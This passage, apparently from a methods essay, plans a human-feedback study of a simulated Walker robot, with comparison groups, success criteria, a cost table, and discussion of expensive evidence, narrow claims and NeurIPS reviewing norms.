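| Scripted | 200 comparisons answered from the benchmark reward | 10 |
| Engineer | The benchmark reward as revised by a different outside engineer for each run | 10 |
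| Retrained | The frozen reward from each of the feedback runs | 10 |

Every agent uses the same learning algorithm and first explores for 10,000 steps, as in *PEBBLE*. For their Walker agents with 1,400 comparisons, Lee and colleagues collected ten batches of 140, one every 20,000 steps. With 200 comparisons, there would be ten batches of 20, and training can pause until the teacher is free.

Teachers are told to choose the clip that looks more like natural walking, with no mention of legs. They also see ten of their pairs twice, as a consistency check. The engineers get the goal in the same words. Each engineer has an hour in total to improve the reward, spread over several days so that they can watch what the Walker does with each version.

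A run counts as good if its final policy passes the tests for leg balance, foot changes, falls and speed in at least 45 of 50 random rollouts. The researchers set the exact thresholds after the pilot and file them before the main runs.

As a second measure, blind raters compare the feedback Walkers with those from the benchmark, scripted and engineer groups, with three judgements for each of the 300 pairs.

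The plan would be to test the feedback group against the benchmark group first, then the scripted group, then the engineers, and to stop at the first p-value above 0.05. Testing in a fixed order keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent without a correction.

The scripted group is the best check on cause because only the answers differ. The comparison with the engineers could easily be inconclusive. If nine of ten runs are good in each group, the study would show that both approaches work, but ten runs per group are too few to show that they work equally well.

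The wages below are guesses, and the computing figure assumes $5 to $25 a run, as in the video-game experiments by Rahtz and by Christiano and colleagues.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 10 people for 2 hours each at $20 an hour, including breaks and waiting | $400 |
| Engineers | 10 people for 2 hours each at $60 an hour, including time to set up | $1,200 |
| Raters | 900 judgements of 20 seconds each at $20 an hour | $100 |
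| Computing | 100 runs: 20 pilot, 50 main and 30 for the engineers to try out rewards | $500 to $2,500 |
| Total | | $2,200 to $4,200 |

Without the engineers, the total falls to about $800 to $2,000, but the paper could then compare feedback only with this one benchmark reward.

The researchers' own time would cost more than any of this. NeurIPS (2026) also requires authors to follow their institution's review process for research with people and to pay at least the local minimum wage. The wages above should meet that minimum in most places, but an ethics review can add weeks.

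### When the evidence costs too much

Lee and colleagues call human feedback "very expensive", and *B-Pref* uses simulated teachers because a benchmark has to evaluate new algorithms quickly. Simulated teachers make sense during development, when recruiting ten people for each of 50 versions of an algorithm would be impractical. But a behaviour claim is usually about the finished version, so researchers need to run the human study only once. The methods that need the least feedback, such as PEBBLE, are also the cheapest to test with people.

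Getting enough computing power is harder for large systems. Jordan and colleagues estimate that a reliable general benchmark takes at least 20 to 50 times as much computing as the usual one, three or five runs. They suggest that researchers who can do only one run ask a question that can be answered with one. The researcher saves a copy of the agent partway through training, changes one thing, continues briefly, measures the effect and returns to the saved copy.

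A researcher testing a feedback method could continue training the same half-trained Walker twice, once with the teacher's real answers and once with the answers shuffled. If the Walker starts using its second leg only with the real answers, and repeating both continuations gives the same result, the teacher's answers probably caused the change. The test covers only one agent at one stage of training, so it doesn't show how often the method works, but it is much better evidence of cause than another video.

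The main reply to the objection that evidence is too expensive is that a researcher with less of it can make a narrower claim, such as "One of our three agents learned to walk on two legs." The NeurIPS rules allow this. Researchers can answer no to the statistics question if error bars would be too expensive, and reviewers are instructed not to penalise honesty about limitations.

It also partly addresses the concern that strict rules favour rich laboratories. Small groups could still publish demonstrations, and careful work isn't always expensive. Yu needed only one machine, and each run with the AI judge cost about $5. Small groups could also share a study. If five laboratories each recruited two teachers and followed the same plan, together they would have the ten feedback runs, with more varied teachers than those at a single university.

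Narrowing a claim, however, doesn't replace the missing experiment. Someone deciding whether to use a robot near people needs to know how often it fails. A paper that reports only that the robot worked once is honest, but it doesn't help with that decision.

Rich laboratories would also make most of the strong claims, and few others could afford to check them. Even the developers of the largest language models may be able to afford only one full training run. Users of that model may need only a narrow claim about it, since they use no other. But a developer who trains the next model in the same way is relying on the broader claim that the method works, which one run can't establish.

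Careful wording can also get lost, as it did in DeepMind's announcement of the backflip. As long as strong claims attract more attention, an author who narrows a claim may be overlooked in favor of one who doesn't. Reviewers could correct this by asking for weaker wording whenever the evidence is thin. At present, authors can answer no to the question about statistics and keep the strong claim in the abstract unless a reviewer notices the mismatch.

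### Room for exploratory work

If every new idea needed ten teachers and a registered plan, researchers would try fewer ideas. The first backflip trained from feedback was worth publishing as soon as it worked. It would still be publishable under the proposed standard if the paper included a few randomly chosen clips and the number of attempts.

Researchers who pre-register a study can still explore the data. Yu ran an unplanned test comparing how often two groups of landers finished on the left, reported the p-value of 0.018 and labelled the result exploratory. Readers can treat it as a lead for a later study.

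The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines also have a category for early ideas, "Concept & Feasibility", which covers highly novel work whose scope is too large to validate in a single paper. These papers can present big ideas with limited tests, but their claims must still have strong support. The bar for originality and significance is high, and a modest demonstration of a new gait might not reach it.

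Negative results have a similar problem. NeurIPS asks for them to be surprising, important and grounded in deeper analysis, so an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped isn't enough. If the Walker study found that seven of the ten feedback Walkers still hop, the result would be useful to anyone planning to rely on the method, but reviewers might reject it for not explaining why. If nine of the ten walked on two legs, reviewers might say that everyone knew this already. A conference could avoid both outcomes by accepting such a study based on its plan, before the results are known, as some psychology journals do.
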